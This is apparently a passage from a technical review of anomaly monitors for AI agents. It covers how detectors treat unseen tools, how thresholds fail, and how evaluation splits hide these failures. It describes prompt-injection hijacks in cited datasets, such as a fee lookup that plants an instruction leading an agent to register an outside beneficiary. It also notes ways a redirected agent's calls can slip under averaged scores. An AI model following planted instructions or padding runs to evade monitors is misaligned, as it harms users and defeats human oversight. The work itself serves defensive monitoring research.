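An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers, called the bottleneck, and then approximately reconstructs the input from them. It learns to keep the reconstruction error low on benign data, and the monitor uses that error as its anomaly score. The assumption is that unfamiliar inputs are harder to reconstruct.

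The errors can be calculated exactly for a linear autoencoder, the simplest type. With b numbers in the bottleneck, the average squared error for the ten known tools is 0.9 − 0.1b, for any b up to nine. The network reconstructs the unseen tool's all-zero vector as the average training call, which has 0.1 in every column, so its squared error is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. With b = 3, the known tools have an average error of 0.6, six times that of the unseen tool. The two are equal at b = 8, and the unseen tool has the higher error only at b = 9, where the network reconstructs every known tool perfectly.

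A reserved column raises the payment's squared error to 1.1, because the linear network always outputs 0 in that column. In a non-linear network, the connections from the reserved column stay near their random starting values, so a payment could change the rest of the output unpredictably. The error in the reserved column would probably stay close to 1.

Reconstruction error can also increase for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as the length of a run. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) combines an autoencoder for whole runs with a second part that checks whether the run fits the user's task. Its F1 was 0.96 on runs of two to five steps but 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to compressing each run into 128 numbers, whatever its length, which increases the error on long, valid runs. A long harmless run could therefore have a larger error than a short run that uses an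 unseen tool.

### Sequence models and smoothing

A sequence model estimates how likely each action is and scores improbable actions highly. The usual score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. A tool that never occurs in training would have a probability of 0 and an infinite score, so builders usually apply smoothing, which reserves some probability for it. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to every count:

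score = −ln[(count + 1) / (N + V)],

where N is the number of training calls and V the number of tools on the list, including unused ones.

With 10,000 training calls and the 11 tools of the example, each known tool scores 2.30 and the unseen tool scores 9.21. They are easy to separate only because all the known tools are equally common. On a list of 40 tools, the unseen tool still scores 9.21, but a known tool with a single training call scores 8.52. This gap is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the amount of data. To flag the first payment without flagging the rare known tool, the builder would have to place the threshold within that gap. Adding 0.01 to each count instead of 1 widens it to 4.6 nats, so the smoothing constant largely determines how much the scores for "never" and "once" differ.

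In models of call order, the score also depends on the previous call. With add-one smoothing on pairs of calls, a first payment scores 8.53 after a tool that occurs 5,000 times in the training data, but only 4.09 after a tool that occurs 20 times. The training data contains few examples of what follows the rarer tool, so no call after it scores very high. For the call after the payment, the model has no history and assigns equal probability to all 40 tools, so any of them scores 3.69.

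A neural sequence model learns to assign a low probability to outputs that never occur in training. If its output list includes an unknown token, the payment should get a high score, though the training data do not determine how high. The model then uses that token as input to the next prediction, and because it was never trained on that input, the scores of the following calls are unreliable. If the software drops names it doesn't recognise, the payment gets no score and passes.

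### One new call in a long run

As in the earlier example of a 20-call run, averaging can hide the high score of a single payment. Suppose an ordinary run has 50 calls with an average score of 2.0 nats. Replacing one ordinary call with the unseen one gives

(49 × 2.0 + 9.21) / 50 = 2.14.

If the scores of ordinary calls vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 50 calls has a standard deviation of 0.14. A run with one payment, which scores 2.14, is then only one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of harmless runs would score at least as high. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs would be near 2.33, so the agent could make two first-ever payments without crossing it. A redirected agent could also lower its average score by adding routine searches.

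If a run's score is the maximum of its call scores, the payment raises it to at least 9.21, however many searches surround it. But longer harmless runs are also more likely to contain a strange call. If one ordinary call in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, about 5% of 50-call runs and 39% of 500-call runs will trigger an alarm. Anyone who uses the maximum should therefore calibrate the threshold on runs of realistic length.

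Dilution also occurs when a monitor averages the encodings before scoring. Suppose it represents a run by the share of calls to each tool and includes a reserved column. One payment among 50 calls puts 0.02 in that column and moves the run about 0.02 from the average benign run. But typical 50-call runs are already about 0.13 from that average because use of the ten known tools varies randomly.

Advani tested this type of encoding on agent runs by averaging the text embeddings of each run's steps and giving the average to three standard detectors. A language model created the anomalies by inserting one to three invalid steps into valid runs. The F1 scores were 0.69 for a variational autoencoder, 0.55 for a one-class SVM and 0.53 for an isolation forest. Advani concludes that averaging dilutes the anomalous steps.

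The detectors were no more precise than random flagging, which the F1 scores do not show. Anomalies made up 836 of the 1,836 test runs, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 0.46. The one-class SVM had a precision of 0.45 and the isolation forest 0.43. Dilution from averaging is a plausible reason, but Advani did not test this by running the same detectors on the same embeddings with a maximum in place of the average. Many of the inserted steps were also ordinary actions in the wrong context, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how detectors score unseen action types.

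### Higher likelihood for foreign images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar reversal in much larger models of images. The researchers trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow can calculate the probability density of any image, and the researchers reported it in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, but photographs of house numbers from a different dataset, SVHN, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so Glow rated the house numbers as more likely by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

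The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the CIFAR-10 photographs. A monitor trained on CIFAR-10 that flagged only low likelihoods would have missed almost all the house numbers.

One early explanation was that the foreign images have a similar mean to the training images but vary less. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes such data as "sitting inside of the training data". The payment's all-zero vector is a small example, because it lies 0.32 from the average training call while every known tool lies 0.95 away. A Gaussian model with independent columns would therefore give it a higher density than any known tool. A Gaussian that also models correlations could flag it, since the ten columns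 sum to 1 for every known call but to 0 for the payment.

In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue that data need not normally lie where the density is highest. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density peaks at the centre, but almost all samples lie some distance away. Their test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, and it detected the foreign data in several of the hard cases. It would also flag the payment in the ten-tool example, because the payment's average similarity is 0.368, while every known tool's is 0.222.

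A better density model may not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density of continuous data depends on the units and coordinates. If f is an invertible change of a single feature, the new density is the old density divided by |f′(x)|. Suppose call durations have a density of 0.2 per second at one second and 0.01 at 60 seconds. On a natural logarithmic scale, the densities become 0.2 and 0.6, so the longer call now looks more normal, although the data contain the same information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can even make the density equal everywhere, so that neither the ordinary likelihood test nor the typicality test can detect anomalies. This argument applies to durations and text embeddings but not to a plain list of tool names, because renaming discrete tools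 does not change their probabilities.

A model can assign high density to a point even when the region around it has very little probability. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes that simple images from outside the training distribution can have high density but occupy regions so thin that the model almost never generates them. Adding a second threshold, based on an estimate of the number of directions in which the data vary around each image, worked much better than using likelihood alone. Researchers have also tried likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises such methods for reducing the evidence to one or a few summary numbers.

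The reversal seems to be much rarer outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple likelihood detector on 47 tabular datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.858, higher than that of any of the 13 other detectors tested. The likelihood detector scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, where eight of the others did too. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower dimension and weaker correlations of tabular data, and in their image experiments the reversal weakened when they kept fewer dimensions.

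This is encouraging for agent monitors that use counts and durations, which are more like spreadsheet columns than pixels. But low dimension alone does not prevent the reversal. It occurs in the ten-tool example, which has only ten dimensions, because the encoding places a new tool near the centre of the data.

### Verdicts by encoding and detector

The table gives the verdict on a single send_money call in the ten-tool example, with a threshold that passes the known tools. "Arbitrary" means the verdict depends on something like the hash function, random starting values or the wording of a description. The columns are not standardised. Standardising them would change "flags" to "passes" in the reserved-column entries for the sphere and the autoencoder. The Gaussian kernel would still flag the payment at γ = 1 but pass it at the default γ of 0.1.

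| Detector | All-zero vector | Reserved column | Hashed name | Untrained token or text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density or one-class SVM, Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 | Passes | Flags | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| One-class SVM, linear kernel | Flags | Flags | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Support vector data description, plain sphere | Passes | Flags | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Nearest neighbour, threshold 0.5 | Flags | Flags | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
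| Isolation forest | Passes | Passes | Passes | Arbitrary |
| Linear autoencoder, bottleneck of three | Passes | Flags | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Sequence model | Passes if the software drops unknown names | Flags if unknown names have their own entry | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |

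## What happens to detection when an agent's tools change

Abbasi and colleagues measured how well detectors of hijacked agents work as more of the agent's tools become unfamiliar. Their detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, but two parts of the mechanism also apply to monitors trained only on harmless runs. Both kinds of detector turn tool names into numbers in the same ways, so either can represent an unseen tool as an all-zero vector or an untrained token. The builder also sets the threshold for both kinds using runs that contain no such input.

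Benign-only monitors will not necessarily err in the same direction as the detectors in this study. What those detectors had learned from attacks helped determine whether an unfamiliar input raised or lowered the score. In a benign-only monitor, that depends on where the encoding places the input relative to the benign data, which is why the ten-tool example produced both verdicts.

### A dataset in which attackers use ordinary tools

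*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents the dataset used in most of these experiments. It contains 12,536 synthetic runs covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the runs in full, including the tools' replies. Coding has 23 tools and the other domains have 20 each, for a total of 103, and no two domains share a tool.

In 5,536 of the runs, an instruction planted in a tool's reply hijacks the agent. Another 4,000 runs are ordinary and harmless. In 1,500 more, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses to follow it. The last 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless runs that look suspicious, such as one in which the agent has to pay a genuine invoice.

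In one hijacked run, a user asks to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score, the account balance and the fees. The result of the fee lookup includes a fake policy requiring the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address for verification. The agent then calls add_beneficiary to register that address with the bank.

Each generated run belongs to a domain, such as banking, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain discarded every run that used a tool from outside its domain. Harmless and hijacked runs therefore draw on the same list of tools. If a test makes those tools unfamiliar to the monitor, they are unfamiliar in both kinds of run, so novelty alone is not evidence of harm. If all the tools were new, a monitor that flags unfamiliar actions by default would flag every run.

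### Hiding tool names from a trained detector

Abbasi and colleagues compared three simple detectors. The first, a behavioural regression, uses ten features that do not identify individual tools, such as the length of the run and the number of distinct tools. Another of these features is the share of calls whose tool name contains a word like "send" or "delete", and it still works for tools that never occurred in training. The second, a combined regression, adds a count of calls to each known tool. The third is a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes the tool names in order, along with the ten behavioural features. It represents all unknown names with the same token.

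The detectors were trained on 8,775 runs and tested on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless ones. Each detector's threshold was the score that flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data, and it stayed fixed during testing. Someone with only benign runs couldn't set a threshold this way.

They then hid a random share of the 103 tool names from the detectors and changed nothing else in the test runs, so any change in the results must come from the missing names. The table compares full tool coverage with zero coverage, where every name is unknown.

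| Detector | AUROC, full coverage | AUROC, zero coverage | False-positive rate, full coverage | False-positive rate, zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The detector that performs best at full coverage performs worst at zero coverage. The combined regression's AUROC falls gradually as coverage drops, to 0.853 at 77.5% coverage, 0.825 at 48.3% and 0.800 at 22.5%. The behavioural regression stays at 0.830 throughout, so including tool counts stops helping and starts to hurt somewhere between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage. The sequence model falls below the combined regression in the same range.

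The false-positive rates matter more to whoever reads the alerts. If 20 of 1,000 runs are attacks, the sequence model raises about 44 false alerts when its training data included every tool and about 722 when it included none. In the second case, its precision would be below 3% even if it caught all 20 attacks.

These rates also depend on which harmless runs are in the test. At full coverage, the combined regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. When 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary, 0.039 if they are all hard negatives, and 0.076 with the mixture in the test set.

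### Holding out whole domains

Hiding names isolates one effect, but a company that gives an agent new tools usually changes the agent's work too. Abbasi and colleagues therefore trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. Each pair of numbers in the table gives two AUROCs for a domain, first for a detector trained on all five domains and then for one trained on the other four.

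| Test domain | Behavioural regression | Combined regression | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.916 → 0.639 |
| Banking | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.915 → 0.736 |
| Web | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.925 → 0.726 |
| Email | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.966 → 0.671 |
| Coding | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.894 → 0.814 | 0.944 → 0.695 |

The changes in the behavioural regression's performance were small enough to be due to chance. In every domain, the sequence model ranked attacks better than the behavioural regression when the tools were familiar and worse when they were not. With unfamiliar tools, the sequence model also fell below the combined regression, but that reversal is exploratory because it was not predicted in the analysis plan.

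The thresholds also failed in new domains. The combined regression's false-positive rate was 12–32% in familiar domains and 50–72% in new ones. In three of the new domains, the sequence model flagged 44–76% of harmless runs, compared with at most 7% before.

That result for the sequence model pools several versions trained with different random seeds. Each version's threshold failed in every new domain, but two versions with the same design and training data can err in opposite directions on the same new tools. This is an example of the "arbitrary" verdict on an untrained token described in the previous section.

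New tasks alone did not cause these failures. When the researchers tested the detectors on 35 unseen tasks that used familiar tools, the changes in AUROC were too small to distinguish from chance. The same was true when they held out the invented users, companies and contacts that appear in the runs.

### Where the extra score comes from

The combined regression computes a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that a run is an attack. It is a sum of three terms:

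logit = tool part + behaviour part + constant.

The software standardises each tool count before fitting the regression. Suppose training runs contain 0.5 searches on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A run without searches then has a standardised count of −0.5. If the regression's weight for searches is −0.4, their absence adds 0.2 to the logit.

In a new domain, no run uses any of the known tools, so the tool part has the same value for every run, the sum of the small contributions from each tool's absence. Abbasi and colleagues found values between 1.65 and 1.90, depending on the domain. The tool part averages zero over the training runs, and only 10.7% to 15.0% of those runs have a value this high. A positive value means that, on balance, the regression learned to associate familiar tools with harmless runs, so their absence counts as evidence of an attack.

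An extra 1.8 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about six. For example, a run's estimated chance of being an attack would rise from 20% to 60% only because its tools are new. An increase like this can push harmless runs in a new domain above the threshold.

The tool part of the score adds the same number to every run, which does not change their order, so this offset cannot explain the lower AUROC. The ranking depends only on the behaviour part. Its weights come from a fit that included the tool counts, and on their own they work less well than the weights of the behavioural regression, which was fitted without tool counts.

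In the sequence model, the untrained input is instead the unknown token, which replaces every new tool. A run that calls five different new tools becomes this token repeated five times, so the model can't tell which tools the agent used or in what order. The token's embedding has also shrunk, as the previous section noted. On average, the tool part of the model scored harmless runs in new domains 6.5 logits higher than harmless training runs, which multiplies the odds by about 680. With familiar tools, the difference was only 0.5.

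### Training the missing input

As a repair, Abbasi and colleagues tested dropout on tool inputs, which hides some tool names during training. For the combined regression, they added a second copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero. For the sequence model, they gave each tool name a 20% chance of being replaced with the unknown token. Both detectors then trained on examples of harmless and hijacked runs with missing names.

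Dropout raised the sequence model's AUROC at zero coverage from 0.674 to 0.794, and the model's false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at all levels of coverage. Dropout did not hurt performance on familiar tools, where the AUROC was 0.943 with it and 0.936 without it. In new domains, the combined regression with dropout ranked runs almost exactly as the behavioural regression did.

Dropout therefore seems to make a detector rely on behaviour when the names are missing, but it doesn't replace the information in the names. Even with dropout, the sequence model's AUROC at zero coverage was below the behavioural regression's 0.830, and it was also lower in each of the five held-out domains.

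The same technique has another effect in a benign-only monitor, because all the runs with hidden names are harmless. Take a sequence model for the office assistant with ten equally common tools. Suppose the builder replaces 20% of the names with the unknown token, both in the history that the model reads and in the names it learns to predict. The token then makes up 20% of the training calls and each known tool 8%. The model's anomaly scores are

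- first payment: −ln 0.20 = 1.61
- ordinary search: −ln 0.08 = 2.53

The payment now looks more normal than a call to any familiar tool, so the repair makes the monitor pass unfamiliar tools by default. A monitor that uses tool counts and is trained only on benign runs would have the same problem if its builder added copies of those runs with the counts set to zero, because the training data would then include the all-zero vector as an example of benign behaviour.

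To keep the alarm, a builder can hide tool names in the history but not in the names the model has to predict. The model then still assigns the first payment a low probability, and it gets some training on what follows an unknown tool. This design suggestion follows from the arithmetic, but Abbasi and colleagues did not test it.

### A threshold can fail without an untrained input

Text embeddings avoid the unknown token. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that embeds each step of a run as text and scores the sequence with a small neural network. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version because the original code was not public. Their version embeds the tool's name, arguments and reply together.

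The detector still ranked attacks above benign behaviour well in the five held-out domains, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.959, compared with 0.998 in familiar domains. But the threshold was unreliable. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. In banking and email, the detector missed many attacks, with recall of only 34.5% and 62.0%.

A false-positive rate of 10.6% is lower than the sequence model's, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would limit precision to 16% even with perfect recall. In the three domains with more false alarms, harmless runs scored 5.2 to 7.4 logits higher than in training, a shift as large as the one caused by the sequence model's untrained token.

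The way Llama wrote the runs probably also contributed to the good rankings. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs but fewer than 5% of hijacked ones, and a simple word-frequency classifier has an AUROC of 0.999. A detector that reads text can pick up such patterns without learning anything about attacks.

Resetting the threshold on local data helped only partly. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled runs from a new domain and chose a threshold to produce the same proportion of alerts as before. This reduced the combined regression's average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%. The sequence model's recall, assuming a 2% attack rate, dropped to between 12% and 27%. A new threshold can control the number of alerts, but it doesn't improve the poor ranking of the runs.

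### What happened on recorded agent runs

AgentDrift's agents are fictional, so Abbasi and colleagues also tested their detectors on 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless recorded runs from AgentDojo, where tool coverage was only 7.5%. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at chance, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. At its original threshold, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

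Unseen tools can't fully explain the failure, because the embedding detector has no untrained tool input and also performed at chance. AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in its tasks, attacks, tool replies and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It does show that the attacks are detectable, since detectors of the same designs had AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo runs and tested on new user tasks from that benchmark.

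A more direct test of the tool effect held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, much like holding out a domain in AgentDrift, and the combined regression did not consistently fall below the behavioural one. The reversal is therefore well supported on one synthetic dataset whose domains share no tools, but it may be weaker or absent elsewhere.

The behavioural regression's strong performance is also partly specific to AgentDrift. The regression relies heavily on the length of the tools' replies, and without those features its AUROC falls by 0.112 to 0.221 in the held-out domains. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the link between short replies and hijacked runs to the model that generated the runs, since even the harmless steps in hijacked runs have short replies. On data without this link, the detector that ignores tool names might not have performed better.

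One monitor did transfer: AlignmentCheck, part of a set of safety tools from Meta called LlamaFirewall. It trains on neither benchmark and has no model of normal behaviour. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the newest action serves some other goal. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

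This monitor can use what a tool's name means, even if no earlier run contains the tool. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the names in AgentDrift from the Llama version, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765. The user's request could also help distinguish an invoice payment from a theft.

Most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would still be false. Its released rule flags a whole run if it flags any action in that run. With Llama, the rule flagged 90.0% of hijacked and 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 0.096, or about nine false alerts for every true one. With Claude, the estimated precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo but 0.054 on AgentDrift, where the rule flagged 31.3% of harmless runs. The AgentDojo results may overstate AlignmentCheck's performance, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

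### A new weather tool and a benign-only autoencoder

Solomon and colleagues ran a more direct test of a model trained only on benign runs. Their system, LumiMAS, uses autoencoders to monitor teams of agents, in this case three agents that together write a seven-day travel guide. In two separate changes, the researchers gave the agents a tool for checking the weather and reworded one agent's description without altering its content. They did not retrain the monitor after either change.

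| Version of the travel planner | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| Reworded agent description | 0.900 | 0.270 | 0.815 |
| New weather tool | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.555 |

Adding one harmless tool caused the monitor to flag 89% of benign runs. It also flagged every faulty run, but this was not an improvement, because it was flagging nearly everything. Before the change, it flagged faulty runs 70 percentage points more often than benign ones; afterwards, the gap was only 11 points. If 2% of runs were faulty, the monitor's precision (the share of flagged runs that are faulty) would fall from about 7% to 2%.

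The paper reports a precision of 0.502 for the weather tool, which is inconsistent with its other figures. With equal numbers of benign and faulty runs, the recall and false-positive rate above imply a precision of about 0.529. The accuracy of 0.555 agrees with the false-positive rate of 0.890, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

The monitor's numerical features don't readily explain why it reacted so strongly, because none of them contains a tool's name. The closest is a count of the distinct tools that each agent used. LumiMAS also has a version that reads embeddings of the agents' text, and another that combines both kinds of information. Solomon and colleagues do not specify which version they used here, but the 25% for the unchanged planner suggests that it was one of the two that use text. In their main tests on the travel planner, the text and combined versions had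 false-positive rates of 23% and 24%, while the numerical one had 40%.

The new tool could have affected these features in several ways. Agent software commonly includes each tool's description in the prompt, which would increase the token count even in runs where no agent checks the weather. The agents might also take an extra step or mention the weather in their reasoning. The paper doesn't separate these effects or report how many runs used the tool.

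Installing a new tool can alter the agents' prompts and habits across all their runs, so a monitor without tool names may flag those changes even if it has no representation of the tool itself.

Solomon and colleagues fitted LumiMAS's autoencoders to benign runs, but they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set in which half the runs contained failures, so the method doesn't rely on benign data alone. This choice of threshold probably contributed to the high false-positive rate before the tools changed. A threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms on benign runs would have been higher, and perhaps fewer runs would have crossed it after the weather tool was added. We can't tell how many without the distribution of scores.

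The experiment also covers only one new tool in one application. It shows that a harmless addition can overwhelm a monitor with false alarms, but 89% is not a typical rate for new tools. The faulty runs don't test whether the monitor would detect misuse of the weather tool, because nearly any run with that tool might have triggered an alarm.

### Benign-only tests that measure one error

Other tests of benign-only monitors on unfamiliar data usually measure either missed anomalies or false alarms, but not both. Zhang and colleagues measured missed anomalies by training SKYNET on benign runs from one collection and testing it on anomalies from three others. It detected every anomaly in two of them and 411 of 497 (82.7%) in the third, ATBench.

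All the benign test runs came from the same collection as the training data, so the false-positive rate of 0.89% does not cover harmless runs from the three new sources. A monitor that flagged every run from an unfamiliar source would have had perfect recall in this test. SKYNET may well have learned something more useful, but showing this would require testing it on harmless runs from the same sources as the anomalies.

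Six other detectors trained on the same benign runs had recall on ATBench ranging from 12.9% to 84.3%. Different thresholds don't fully explain this range, because the detector with the lowest recall had a higher false-positive rate (4.8%) than the one with the highest recall (2.1%). Much of the response to unfamiliar runs therefore seems to depend on the detector's design, as the calculations for the ten-tool example suggested.

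Advani also tested the monitor, trained on 5,752 benign runs, on two outside collections that contain only anomalies. It detected 86% of the 3,802 runs in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of the 184 failure logs in Who&When, missing roughly 530 and 15 respectively. Because neither collection contains harmless runs, these tests can't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms on unfamiliar data.

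False alarms can also occur when nothing about the agent has changed. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tests a monitor that records the ranges of many statistics in normal reference runs and raises an alarm when a value leaves its range or an event occurs that those runs never contained. When the ten reference runs were very similar, the monitor flagged 10% of unchanged runs of the video game Seaquest and 18% in a task that adjusts computing capacity to demand. When the ten runs were more varied, those rates were 6% and 1%.

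The number of reference runs was the same here, and only their variety differed. For an agent with many tools, a builder might therefore gain more from a few benign runs of each rare task than from many more runs of the common ones. Such runs would not help with tools that nobody has used yet.

A complete test would include harmless and harmful uses of the same new tools and report the errors on both. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found none that held out every tool in the test set or reported tool coverage for every split. One of the eleven, which tested a behavioural firewall, replaced 20% of the tools, but only in benign traffic. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026) proposes a benchmark of agent runs with a changing set of tools, which would score methods on how well they handle added, removed and entirely unseen tools.

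## Why held-out test sets miss the failure

Builders usually test a monitor on runs held out from its training data. If they pick those runs at random, nearly every tool in the test set also occurs in training, so the test measures how the monitor handles new runs of familiar kinds. A monitor can therefore score well whether it flags every unseen tool or passes them all.

### How rarely a random split produces an unseen tool

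In an 80/20 split, each run has a 20% chance of going into the test set. If m harmless runs use a tool, the tool is missing from the training data only when all m go into the test set, which happens with probability 0.2ᵐ. The expected number of test runs that use a tool unseen in training is therefore m × 0.2ᵐ.

| Harmless runs that use the tool | Chance that training has none of them | Expected test runs with the tool unseen |
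|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.0016 |

Suppose the office assistant's builders have 1,000 harmless runs and 40 tools. Thirty of the tools occur in dozens of runs each. Of the other ten, five occur in one run, three in two runs and two in three runs. The expected number of test runs with an unseen tool is then

5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.024 = 1.29,

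out of 200 test runs. A monitor that flags every unseen tool would therefore have a false-positive rate only about 0.6 percentage points higher than one that passes them all. The two monitors would respond in opposite ways to the first invoice payment, but a test of this size could easily miss the difference.

Cross-validation repeats the split so that every run is in the test set once. This reduces the random variation, but the average share of test runs with an unseen tool is still 0.6%. Collecting more runs with the same tools lowers the share, because a tool that occurred in two runs may then occur in four. Repeating the split can't add a tool that nobody has used yet to the training or test set.

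### What stricter splits leave familiar

Researchers have several stricter ways to divide the data, and most of them can leave every action type familiar.

| Data divided by | What is new in the test set | What can stay familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Run, at random | Individual runs | Tasks, tools, attacks and source |
| Time | Whatever first appeared after the cut-off | Most tasks and tools |
| Task | The users' tasks | Every tool |
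| Attack family | The method of attack | Every tool and system call |
| Dataset | The source, and usually much else with it | Possibly some tools and tasks |
| Action type | The withheld tools | The agent, the source and many tasks |

A split by time is the easiest to arrange. *Try with Simpler* (2023), which evaluates methods for finding anomalies in computer logs, keeps the log sequences in time order when dividing them, whereas earlier work often shuffled them first. An event type that first appears late in the log can therefore occur only in the test set. The paper also reports how many event types in each test set are absent from the training set, which is close to reporting tool coverage.

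*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much splitting the data by task changes the results for agents. The detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they were not benign-only monitors. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks and 34 tools. With about 55 sessions per task, a random split puts sessions from practically every task in both training and testing. Zavrak compared the random split with one that assigns 70% of the tasks to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing.

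| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (tool name, hash of the arguments, response length) | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content (text embeddings of arguments and responses) | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Zavrak attributes the gap to memorisation. Different tasks use different sets of tools, so a detector can recognise a task by its tools and repeat what it learned about that task in training. The metadata result on new tasks is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three random seeds.

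The content features lose fewer points than the metadata, and Zavrak takes this as a sign that they capture differences between harmless and attacked sessions that carry over to new tasks. But their ranking errors grow by a larger factor. With content features, the share of pairs in which the harmless session scores higher than the attacked one rises almost 14-fold, from 0.8% to 10.9%. With metadata, it rises about 3.5-fold, from 10.2% to 36.0%.

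AUROC could fall even if every tool in the test tasks also appeared in training. A tool used in five of the 80 tasks has a 0.2% chance of being absent from all 56 training tasks. With 34 tools across 80 tasks, many tools probably recur often enough to appear in training. Zavrak does not report how many tools in the test tasks were unseen, so the fall in AUROC doesn't show how the detectors respond to new tools.

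ATBench, another dataset in the same study, is an exception because even a random split should leave many of its tools unseen in training. It has 2,084 tools but only 999 sessions, with a median of two or three calls each, so most tools probably occur in just one or two sessions. The best classifier that Zavrak tested on ATBench had an AUROC of 0.784, against 0.975 on new RAS-Eval tasks. Zavrak attributes the lower score to ATBench's shorter sessions and subtler attacks, but unseen tools may also have contributed. A single score for all the test sessions can't show whether they did, because it combines sessions that have an unseen tool with those that don't.

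### A new attack built from familiar actions

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held out whole families of attack. They recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent, each in its own isolated container. For each session they kept a trace of the system calls from the agent's processes and the application record, which includes the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. They also trained their detectors on labelled attacks.

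The attacks fall into seven families, such as command injection, credential theft and exhaustion of computing resources. King and colleagues removed one family at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on it. They also moved the harmless sessions that ran on the same tool servers as those attacks to the test set. This is a good precaution because unfamiliar servers then occur in both harmless and harmful test sessions, so detectors can't use them to tell the two apart.

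The table gives the average AUROC for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Evidence | All families in training | Tested family held out |
|---|---|---|
| Application record | 0.922 | 0.703 |
| System calls | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |

The held-out attacks are new to the detector, but the actions in them may be familiar. In every session, the agent had the same five built-in tools for reading files, writing files, searching text, running commands and fetching web pages. In some sessions, it also had tools from outside servers. The trace covered the same 15 system calls in every session. A program that steals credentials opens a file, reads it, connects to another computer and sends data, all of which also happen in ordinary sessions.

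Typical harmless and harmful sessions have similar counts. The median number of connections is 29 in harmless sessions and 31 in harmful ones, and the median number of newly started programs is seven in both. The large differences are among the most extreme sessions. The 99th percentile for connections is 259 in harmless sessions and 93,907 in harmful ones. Much of the evidence in the counts therefore comes from how often a session does something ordinary.

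The features also exclude tool names, so a call to a new tool from an outside server would only add one to a count. Only one of the 86 features measures novelty relative to the training data. It counts fields in the tools' descriptions that no harmless server in the training data had.

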